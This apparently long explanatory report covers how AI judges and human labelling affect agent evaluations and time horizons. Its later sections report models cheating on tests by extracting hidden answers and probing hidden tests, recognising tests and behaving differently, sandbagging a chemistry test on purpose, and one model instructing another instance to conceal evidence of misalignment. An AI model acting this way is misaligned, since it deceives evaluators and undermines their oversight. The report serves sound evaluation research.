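The best result for AI judges comes from Zhang and Branson's experiment, where the task was to compare code with a reference solution that an expert had already written and explained. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of mistakes that a rater catches and the share of sound decisions that it accepts. With the reference solution, it was 0.757 for Claude and 0.767 for Codex, compared with 0.771 for the second human evaluator. Codex caught 86% of the mistakes and the human evaluator caught 60%, so Codex was the better rater if missing a mistake is much worse than raising a false alarm.

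Caban's survey had a similar success on a task that required careful reading. Models from NVIDIA, Google and Alibaba independently classified the same 55 papers. The four raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834 on whether a paper reported any agreement statistic that corrects for chance, which met Caban's strictest threshold. They differed much more on whether a paper had used a suitable statistic properly. One rater found fault with about 61% of the papers and another with about 84%.

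Examples rated by humans can also help an AI judge. To rate a model's new argument against one of the LMCA texts, Cooper and colleagues show another model the existing arguments against that text and their human ratings. They describe the results as fairly accurate. Here, as in the brain-recording experiment, an expert has already worked on the same problem, and the judge applies that work to new attempts. This saves a lot of labour only when there are many attempts at each problem, because each new problem still needs an expert's work.

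### Whether errors multiply

An evaluation can go wrong before the judge sees any work. Caban divides it into three stages and argues that their errors multiply:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability being measured, V₂ is how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and V₃ is how well the scoring works. If the three values are 70%, 80% and 75%, the evaluation retains at most 42% of its validity.

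Good evidence points to problems in the first two stages. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one test. In another, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. But Caban found no usable figure for scoring quality in any of the five test set-ups the paper examines, so the formula has not yet produced a complete result for a real evaluation.

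Caban presents the formula as a heuristic rather than a theorem, and the 42% depends on how the errors overlap. If the three stages spoil 30, 20 and 25 of 100 test results, 42 good results remain when the errors are independent, 70 when they overlap as much as possible, and 25 when they never overlap. On this reading, 42% is a reasonable guess but not an upper limit.

Caban expects the true figure to be lower than the formula suggests when models from one company handle several stages. This is plausible, but for a different reason. A judge may overlook faults in tasks that a related model wrote, which would make the estimates for the separate stages too high to begin with.

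False alarms are a bigger problem when a judge checks a long run step by step and a single flagged step fails the whole run. Zhang and Branson's evaluators rated about 26 decisions per run. Claude without the reference flagged 8% of sound decisions. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one decision in 89% of flawless runs and in 95% of runs with three mistakes, which is close to the average number. The verdict on a whole run would therefore be almost useless for telling whether it contained mistakes.

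A rule that fails a run for any flagged step becomes stricter as runs get longer, even if neither the agents nor the judge change. Even careful human judges have this problem. At the second evaluator's error rates, a person would reject 77% of the runs that the first evaluator considered flawless, and 98% of those with three mistakes. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster on a few debatable decisions, so a person would reject fewer than 77% of the flawless runs.

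Zhang and Branson averaged the judges' scores over 24 runs for each combination of model and prompt, which cancelled out most of the random errors. They could then show that newer models and better prompts helped, although the judges could not reliably certify any single run. Averaging does not correct for a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

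## How scoring errors change a result, and what human checks cost

Evaluators can correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient if they know how often it is wrong. To find out, they need people to score some of the same work, which brings back part of the cost the judge was supposed to save. An invented evaluation with round numbers shows how much an imperfect judge can distort a measurement of autonomy and what the correction costs.

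### A success rate that is too high

Suppose a model works alone on 1,000 runs and succeeds in 400 of them, or 40%. An AI judge passes 90% of the successes (its recognition rate) and 20% of the failures (its false-pass rate). It therefore passes 480 runs, made up of 360 successes and 120 failures, and the measured success rate is 48%.

Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can undo this. The observed rate is

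observed = recognition rate × true rate + false-pass rate × (1 − true rate),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − false-pass rate) / (recognition rate − false-pass rate).

Here the corrected success rate is (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening. It works only if the judge passes successful attempts more often than failed ones.

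The judge also makes models look more alike than they are. If the model's true success rate rises from 40% to 50%, its reported score rises only from 48% to 55%. The missed successes and false passes cancel out at a true rate of two-thirds, and above that the reported score is too low.

Error rates like these occur in practice. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs that search source code for security flaws, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. Three people labelled a sample of the items Claude judged. The sample included 400 decisions about whether to accept part of an agent's work, and the majority voted to accept in 281 of them and to reject in 119. Claude accepted 95% of the work that the majority accepted and 15% of the work that the majority rejected.

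Claude's overall acceptance rate was still 71%, close to the annotators' 70%, because its 14 missed successes nearly offset its 18 false passes. If only 40% of the work had been acceptable, Claude would have reported 47% with the same error rates. Its kappa with the annotators across all 600 decisions in the check was 0.85, which meets the strictest threshold Caban proposes. Good agreement on one set of work therefore does not guarantee an accurate success rate on another.

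### When the model judges itself

If the model in the invented evaluation judges its own runs, it still recognises 90% of the successes, but it also passes 35% of the failures, perhaps because it favours its own output or judges with the same misconceptions it had during the task. It passes 360 successes and 210 failures out of 1,000 runs, so the reported success rate is 57%.

If the evaluators correct the score using the 20% false-pass rate they measured for the first judge, they get (0.57 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 53%. With the new false-pass rate of 35%, they get the right answer, (0.57 − 0.35) / 0.55, or 40%.

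Suppose a rival model actually succeeds in 45% of runs and the stricter judge scores it at 51.5%. The self-judged model is 5 points worse but appears 5.5 points better. The old correction increases this false lead to about 8 points, because it gives the rival its true 45% and the self-judged model 53%. Dividing by 0.70 enlarges every difference between the two scores, including the part that comes from the judges.

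*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real data, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B when graded against those answers, but two AI judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened these gaps to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded a lead for Gemma.

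The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The rate at which they recognized right answers exceeded the rate at which they passed wrong ones by only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Self-preference cannot explain the reversal, because one of the judges was Gemma 4 31B, from the same family as the model it scored too low. A ranking can go wrong whenever a judge's error rates differ between models, for whatever reason.

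A shared correction can also give a wrong result when the rates look similar. On maths questions, the two models were nearly tied, and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judges assessed them. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with confidence intervals that excluded a tie.

### The same errors in a time horizon

False passes can distort a time horizon much more than they distort a success rate. Suppose a model has a true horizon of 8 hours and a curve of steepness β = 0.6 in METR's formula, and the judge passes every successful run. The apparent horizon is the task length at which the judge passes half of all runs.

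If the true success rate at that length is *P* and the false-pass rate is *f*, then *P* + *f*(1 − *P*) = 0.5, so *P* = (0.5 − *f*) / (1 − *f*). With a false-pass rate of 20%, *P* is 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%. In METR's formula, the number of doublings above the true horizon is −ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) / β, which is 0.51 / 0.6 = 0.85. The apparent horizon is therefore 8 × 2^0.85, or about 14 hours.

| False-pass rate | True success rate where the judge passes half | Doublings above the true horizon | Apparent horizon |
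|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 8 hours |
| 5% | 47% | 0.18 | 9 hours |
| 20% | 37.5% | 0.85 | 14 hours |
| 35% | 23% | 2.0 | 32 hours |

At a false-pass rate of 50%, the apparent horizon would be infinite, because the judge would pass at least half of the runs no matter how long the tasks were. If the judge also marked one in ten successful runs as failures, the last two horizons in the table would be about 11 and 25 hours.

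METR fits a curve to all the results instead of reading off one point, so refitting it would give somewhat different numbers. With a false-pass rate of 20%, the observed success rate never falls below 20%, even on tasks the model cannot do. METR's formula has no such floor, so the fitted horizon would depend on how many tasks of each length the collection contains.

Software scores the attempts behind METR's published horizons and people check the suspicious ones, so the horizons do not contain errors of this size. The calculation matters for longer, more open-ended work that only a judge can score.

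If every model had the same false-pass rate and the same β, all horizons would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would still be right. But newer models may be better at producing failed work that looks successful. A rise in the false-pass rate from 5% to 20% would look like two-thirds of a doubling, or more than two months of progress at the pace METR found in November.

### What it costs to measure the judge's errors

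To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, evaluators need about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² cases. For a false-pass rate of 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 cases, all of which must be failed runs.

If an expert takes half an hour per run and charges $200 an hour, each label costs $100 and the 246 labels cost $24,600. But nobody knows for certain which runs failed until someone checks them. If the true failure rate is 60%, people have to label about 410 random runs to find 246 failures, which costs $41,000. The 164 successes they also find are enough to estimate the recognition rate to within about 5 points. Labelling all 1,000 runs would cost $100,000.

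Half an hour is probably too little to check a task that takes a person a week, so the actual cost could be several times higher. Reducing the margin of error to 2.5 points would also raise the cost, because it takes 984 failures, more than the 600 in the whole evaluation. A margin of 10 points takes only 62 failures, which means checking 103 random runs for about $10,300. But that margin leaves a lot of doubt, because in the time-horizon example, false-pass rates of 10% and 30% give apparent horizons of about 10 and 23 hours.

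Evaluators who have paid people to label 410 randomly chosen runs could also ignore the AI judge and report the share of those runs that people labeled as successes. This gives the success rate to within 4.7 percentage points. The corrected AI score is slightly less precise, at 5.0 points, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of other runs.

Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for the correction to beat human labels alone. A judge that recognises successes and failures equally well must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of model answers, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

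The correction can reduce bias and still leave the result imprecise. Lee and colleagues used a tenth of the human votes on Chatbot Arena to correct GPT-4.1-mini's scores, which reduced the bias for all six models they tested. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### Combining many AI scores with few human ones

The correction uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates, although a random sample of labels also shows directly how often the model succeeds. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that uses both kinds of information. It takes the AI's average score on the unlabelled runs and adds the average difference between the human and AI scores on the labelled ones:

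estimate = average AI score + average of (human score − AI score).

Suppose the judge passes 48% of a large number of unlabelled runs. In the labelled sample, it passes 49% and people pass 41%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high in that sample, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled runs is 48 − 8 = 40%. This correction requires no assumptions about how the judge works or why it errs.

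The human and AI scores on each labelled run tend to rise and fall together, so their difference usually varies less than the human score alone, which makes the estimate more precise. If the judge is poor, the difference can vary more, making the estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight λ that multiplies every AI score in the formula. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 uses only the human scores. Software picks the value that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the AI scores are biased.

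The table gives the 95% margins of error for the invented evaluation. In each case, people have labelled 410 randomly chosen runs of the model, and the judge has scored an unlimited number of others.

| Method | Judge passes 20% of failures | Judge passes 35% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.7 points | ±4.7 points |
| Error correction with freshly measured rates | ±5.0 | ±7.3 |
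| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±3.8 | ±4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±3.4 | ±4.0 |

With the stricter judge and the best weight, the 410 labels give as precise a result as 775 labels without a judge, which saves $36,500. The agent's computing time also costs money, so runs may be scarce, and the saving is then smaller. With only 1,000 runs, 590 of them unlabelled, the margin is 4.0 points. Labelling those 590 as well would reduce it to 3.0 points and cost another $59,000.

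The self-judging model in the right-hand column makes the estimate less precise but does not push it upwards, which is a large advantage when models share blind spots. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method that remains valid even if evaluators check the results as labels come in and stop once the results are precise enough. The tests included judges that all scored too generously, judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The results stayed valid each time because they depended on people auditing a random sample, not on the judges' accuracy.

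### What the human labels have to be like

These guarantees depend on which runs people label. If staff pick the runs that look interesting, or only those the judge was unsure about, the judge's errors in the sample will not represent its errors elsewhere. People can label some types of run more often than others, as long as the analysis gives each type its proper weight. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends more human ratings for the types of work where AI ratings are a poor guide to human ones.

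Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled runs to come from the same model and the same mix of tasks as the unlabelled runs. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan and Gladen's correction remains valid even if the labelled sample contains a different share of successes, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption is risky when the labelled sample comes from another model.

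A new model therefore usually needs new labels. At $41,000 each, checks on six models a year would cost $246,000. For a time horizon, the sample also needs enough tasks near the length where the judge passes half of the runs, because scoring errors there determine the estimated horizon. A judge that is strict on short tasks but passes 35% of failures on long ones would still produce a horizon of about 32 hours in the example above.

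The human labels also have to be right, because both methods estimate what the labellers would have reported if they had scored every run. If the labellers recognise every success but also pass 10% of the failures, the estimate will settle at 46% when the true success rate is 40%, however many labels the evaluators collect.

For some kinds of work, even expert labels may be unreliable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how models respond when users disagree with them. Two experts judged whether a model kept to its claim or changed it, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.54. The AI judge's kappa with one of them was 0.52. The judge therefore agreed with that expert almost as well as the other expert did, but a false-pass rate measured against either expert would partly reflect that expert's opinions.

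Using several labellers helps if their errors differ. The three annotators in *CheckerBench* disagreed on 57 of the 600 items. With a single annotator, one person's judgment would have decided those items. But three labels per run would raise the cost of the hypothetical check from $41,000 to $123,000, which is more than a single labeller would charge to label every run.

### Guidance on validating AI graders

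*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, November 2026) warns that a claim about a model's safety is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. In other guidance, Anthropic recommends calibrating graders against expert labels, reporting the agreement, reading a sample of transcripts by hand, and considering a different model for scoring than the one being tested.

This advice is sensible, but an agreement figure is not enough to correct a success rate. Fiedler asks evaluators to report both of the judge's error rates, with confidence intervals, and to compare them across the tested models. Reports should also state whether the scores are raw or corrected, and whether humans labelled outputs from every tested model or only one. If the judge is poor, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of looking for the formula that gives the most favourable result.

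It helps to hide more than the judge's scores from human labellers. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models invent facts about their users, a human annotator labelled 400 of about 143,600 claims. The annotator saw the claims in random order, without the judge's verdict or reasoning or the name of the model that had produced each one. The small share of claims labelled hardly affects the precision of such a check, which depends almost entirely on the number of labels.

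Some judges make several small decisions and combine them into one label, so it also matters which of these people check. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares the final labels with human ones, because a final label could be wrong even when most of the small decisions are right.

Evaluators also have to repeat the check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises calibrating AI graders against experts frequently when they score research, where experts may disagree about what counts as thorough. Its example is Descript, a video-editing company that moved from manual grading to AI graders with periodic human calibration. There is little advice on how many human labels to keep. Kim notes that evaluators typically report how well a judge agrees with people and then use the judge in their place, with no formal basis for choosing the sample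 size.

Software can make these human checks either easier or nearly worthless. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying an Anthropic plugin that helps developers build evaluations, using conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin was unusually good at finding faults in the assistant. But at one point Claude showed the reviewers only the totals for each label and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which they could not know without seeing the conversations. Husain and a colleague eventually had Claude build a web page where they could read and label each conversation. A page like that could shorten the half hour per label, by far the largest cost in the invented evaluation, while leaving the judgement to people.

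## Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

Having humans label a random sample of runs corrects for a judge's errors, but not for misleading behaviour by the model being tested. If a model fails a task on purpose, the human labellers will agree with the judge that it failed, and the estimate will be too low however many labels they collect. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that merely recognises a test may look better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

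### Cheating in METR's tests

METR counts a run as cheating, or reward hacking, if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one software task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score its work.

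METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It gave no percentage, but it published how much the time horizon changed depending on how it treated the cheating runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
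| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At the pace METR found in November, horizons would take over 16 months to grow that much. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

Each way of scoring cheating assumes something different about how the model would have done without it. Suppose a model attempts long tasks 100 times, succeeding honestly in 20 runs, failing in 50 and cheating in 30. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success, and 29% (20 out of 70) if the evaluators leave those runs out. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could have solved none of the 30 honestly, which is probably too harsh, since it may have cheated on some only because that was quicker. Leaving the runs out assumes that it would have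 done as well on them as on the other 70, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Leaving runs out can also remove whole tasks. In Sol's case, METR had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who wants to know how much finished work to expect. It is less useful for judging danger, because it can make a model look less capable than it is, and extracting hidden source code takes some skill. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

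Sol is an extreme case. According to an AI-generated news report by Smith, the horizon of the earlier GPT-5.4 was about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that another tester, the company Scale AI, caught models looking up the answers to benchmark questions online.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that models cheated even though they knew users would not want them to, so misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain cheating. METR also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators therefore can't safely use a model's cheating rate on one test to correct its results on another.

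### Why people read the flagged runs

Several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. They do this partly because a single sentence in the instructions can determine whether a clever solution is allowed, and partly because the collection has so few long tasks that a handful of wrong verdicts could shift the horizon by hours.

Human reviewers can also misjudge whether a model cheated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on honeypots, tasks that deliberately offer a chance to cheat. AI graders marked some runs as cheating. After skimming those runs and reading the model's explanations, peralice thought the graders had bugs, but a closer look showed that the graders were right. The numbers the model said it had used differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered. A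 reviewer therefore has to check what the model did, which takes much longer than reading its account.

Reviewing flagged runs also doesn't catch cheating that nobody flagged. METR could estimate roughly how much it misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged runs, provided the readers can recognise cheating.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an article in The Decoder (*OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers evaluators expect. The summary gives no rates. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and AI auditing agents do part of this work by searching for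 misbehaviour.

Neo Research, a safety-testing lab in Singapore, adapted an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. In June 2026, it published how often several Chinese models treated the situation as a safety test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rate of 60% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. A report on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC gives 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The rates for Chinese models had been near zero only a few months earlier.

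DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. Neo Research attributed the model's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment, so a low score is not necessarily a good sign.

These percentages would probably differ in another test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 conference paper, surveyed open-weight models in similar scenarios, and most hardly ever mentioned a test. Recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. It disappeared even in capable models when the researchers removed instructions that encouraged the models to reflect on their own thinking.

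What a model writes also doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognised tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. Neo Research's measure could also overstate a model's ability to recognise tests, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100% even though it couldn't tell tests from real use.

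Models have become more likely to recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that it might be in a test, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about their situation during training meant to improve their capabilities. Test recognition may therefore increase as a side effect of making models more capable.

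### Behaving differently because of it

Neo Research's percentages measure only whether the models recognised tests, although some news coverage said that the models also changed their behaviour. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about the test and keep everything else the same.

peralice did this by adding one line to the prompt of a honeypot, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it went only from 57% to 53%.

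This makes Fable 5.2's apparent honesty harder to interpret. It cheated about 10% of the time across all the honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with accidental flaws in its scoring, it exploited them. The model may have become more honest, better at spotting traps, or both. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

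*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The same question arises for this report, and METR had anticipated the difficulty in June. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

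In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how agents respond, in tests and in real use, when they come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. One would expect the opposite from models that behave well when they think somebody is watching.

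Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that thinks the test is about persistence may ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

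The 2026 conference paper *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. Its rate of compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its limits.

A model can behave differently in a test and in real use without recognising the test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a test in which a model designs a company's security. The model may believe that the job is real, but the results can still mislead if its actual job is different. Such a difference in tasks could explain part of the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, but not the effect of naming the test's purpose, because only the instructions changed in that experiment.

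Anthropic has gone further and changed the model instead of the prompt. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes one of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Researchers identified an internal signal that distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation, and suppressed it. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing random signals had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model does not alone explain the result. This is good evidence that recognising tests was making the model look safer than it was.

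Recognising a test can also raise a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of finding obscure information online and decrypted the answers.

Evaluators can't apply one general correction for evaluation awareness, because it made some models look better and others worse. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests more like real use, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing models' recognition of tests. Suppression requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers may not have. It may also mislead evaluators who treat recognition as a single quantity, since models behave very differently depending on whether they identify a situation as a test of ability or a test of safety.

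### Failing on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability, matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score may lead a company to release a model with fewer safeguards. Quartz describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model was supposed to do well on a chemistry test, but read in its instructions that models with high scores would not be released. After reasoning about this, it answered six of the ten questions wrong. The experiment shows that a model can underperform when it has a reason to, but not how often models do so when no one gives them a reason.

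To underperform effectively, a model also has to know what the test measures. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the evaluation but was completely wrong about its purpose in about 70% of the samples. Such errors, along with models' poor forecasts of their own success, make it difficult for now for models to underperform precisely. A clumsy attempt can still spoil a measurement, even if it doesn't produce the intended score.

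METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. An AI reviewed the model's written reasoning for signs of it and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the review's results were not misleading. Partly on this basis, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

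The method was reasonable at the time. METR had planted clues to questions that models could not otherwise answer, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell when a model used them. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, that reasoning almost always showed that it had used the clue. Written reasoning has since become less useful for such checks, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

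The company's answers matter because outsiders can't see how it trained the model. For example, if a company rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this with Sol. But a judgment based on these answers also depends on the honesty and knowledge of the company selling the model.

### When a model inspects itself

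A model that reviews its own work might be least reliable at finding the faults that matter most. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and a fresh session of the same model reviews the run. If training did not teach the model that a certain shortcut is forbidden, the reviewer will probably overlook it too. Worse, if the model cheated in pursuit of high scores for itself or its successors, the reviewer may have the same goal and hide the evidence.

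The first half of this argument, about blind spots, assumes that whatever caused the fault also affects the review. That is likely when the fault is a misconception, but less likely for much of the cheating that METR found, because the models could recognise that users would object. A reviewer with the same ability may well report the cheating when asked directly, especially if it gains nothing by omitting it.

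The second half, about motives, assumes a lot more. The reviewer must have a goal that lasts beyond the current session, realise that an honest verdict would harm that goal, and care more about the goal than about its instructions. Current models show traces of this. According to METR, incidents that OpenAI reported for Sol included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. This is worrying, although a model that has to instruct another instance apparently can't count on it to conceal the evidence unasked. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. Some of this reasoning favoured oversight, for instance when the model added warnings or asked OpenAI to exclude its output from training.

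Other evidence points against a common motive. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. Two of the models often refused safety-related work, but an open refusal is easy to notice. Claude has also reported its own unauthorised actions in Anthropic's self-assessments. None of this is conclusive, since a model could have behaved well in the sabotage test because it recognised the test.

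Using a different company's model as the evaluator should help most against a shared motive, because that model is less likely to protect the one it is judging. It helps less against blind spots. In Zhang and Branson's experiment with brain recordings, Codex missed 22 of the 159 mistakes when it had the reference solution. Claude caught 72% of all the mistakes, so if its errors had been independent of Codex's, it would have caught about 16 of those 22. It caught 7. This does not prove that the models themselves share blind spots, because some mistakes are hard for any reader to find and both judges used the same reference and rubric.

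A more direct test would use runs in which people have already identified the cheating. Several models could review all the runs, and researchers could compare how often each model misses its own cheating with how often it misses other models' cheating. If a model missed its own cheating no more often than an unrelated model missed that same cheating, there would be little reason to exclude it as a reviewer, at least for that kind of fault.

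When a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, changing the evaluator does not help, since a human expert and an unrelated AI would both see the same unrepresentative behaviour. To detect the difference, evaluators need to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track this difference directly.

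## AI companies measuring how far their own models work alone

Models can recognise when they are being tested, and records of their ordinary work avoid this problem. AI companies hold most of these records. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used them to estimate how much of their own research and development (R&D) their models do without help. In most cases, an AI did the rating.

### Anthropic's automation index

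In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measurements of the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic wants to track how close it is to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successor without people.

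A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company listed about 15,000 R&D tasks from a sample of July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the tasks were carried out and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

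The rating scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured, but it at least collaborated with staff on more than 90% of it.

On the scale Feng and colleagues proposed, an employee supervising AL4 work would be an approver or an observer. The rating therefore depends partly on what staff choose to hand over. If a researcher keeps designing experiments themselves because they enjoy it, that work stays at a low level however good Claude is at it.

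IT之家 mentions no human check of the ratings. Errors near the AL4 boundary could matter a lot, because nearly two-thirds of the work is collaborative and lies just below it. If the judge wrongly rated a tenth of the collaborative work as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the share of work that Claude really leads, *L*, would be given by *L* + 0.1 × (90 − *L*) = 26. That makes *L* about 19%, compared with the 26% rated as AL4.

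The same error would not easily explain the growth since February. If the judge had rated a tenth of the collaborative work too high that month, it could have reported a total below 1% only if Claude was collaborating on less than a tenth of the work. That is unlikely, because the company already used Claude for much of its programming. The rise is therefore better supported than the 26% figure, provided the judge applied the same standard to both months and had equally good records for each.

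Any share of work also depends on how one counts the work. If the 378 detailed categories all counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and restarting crashed training runs could count as much as deciding which model to train. Weighting the categories by staff time would make the most automated work almost disappear from the index, because people spend less time on a task once Claude takes it over.

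People see very little of what the agents do. According to IT之家, a monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. Reviewers can use those 50 to check whether the most urgent alarms are real, but not to estimate how much the system overlooks, because the transcripts aren't a random sample.

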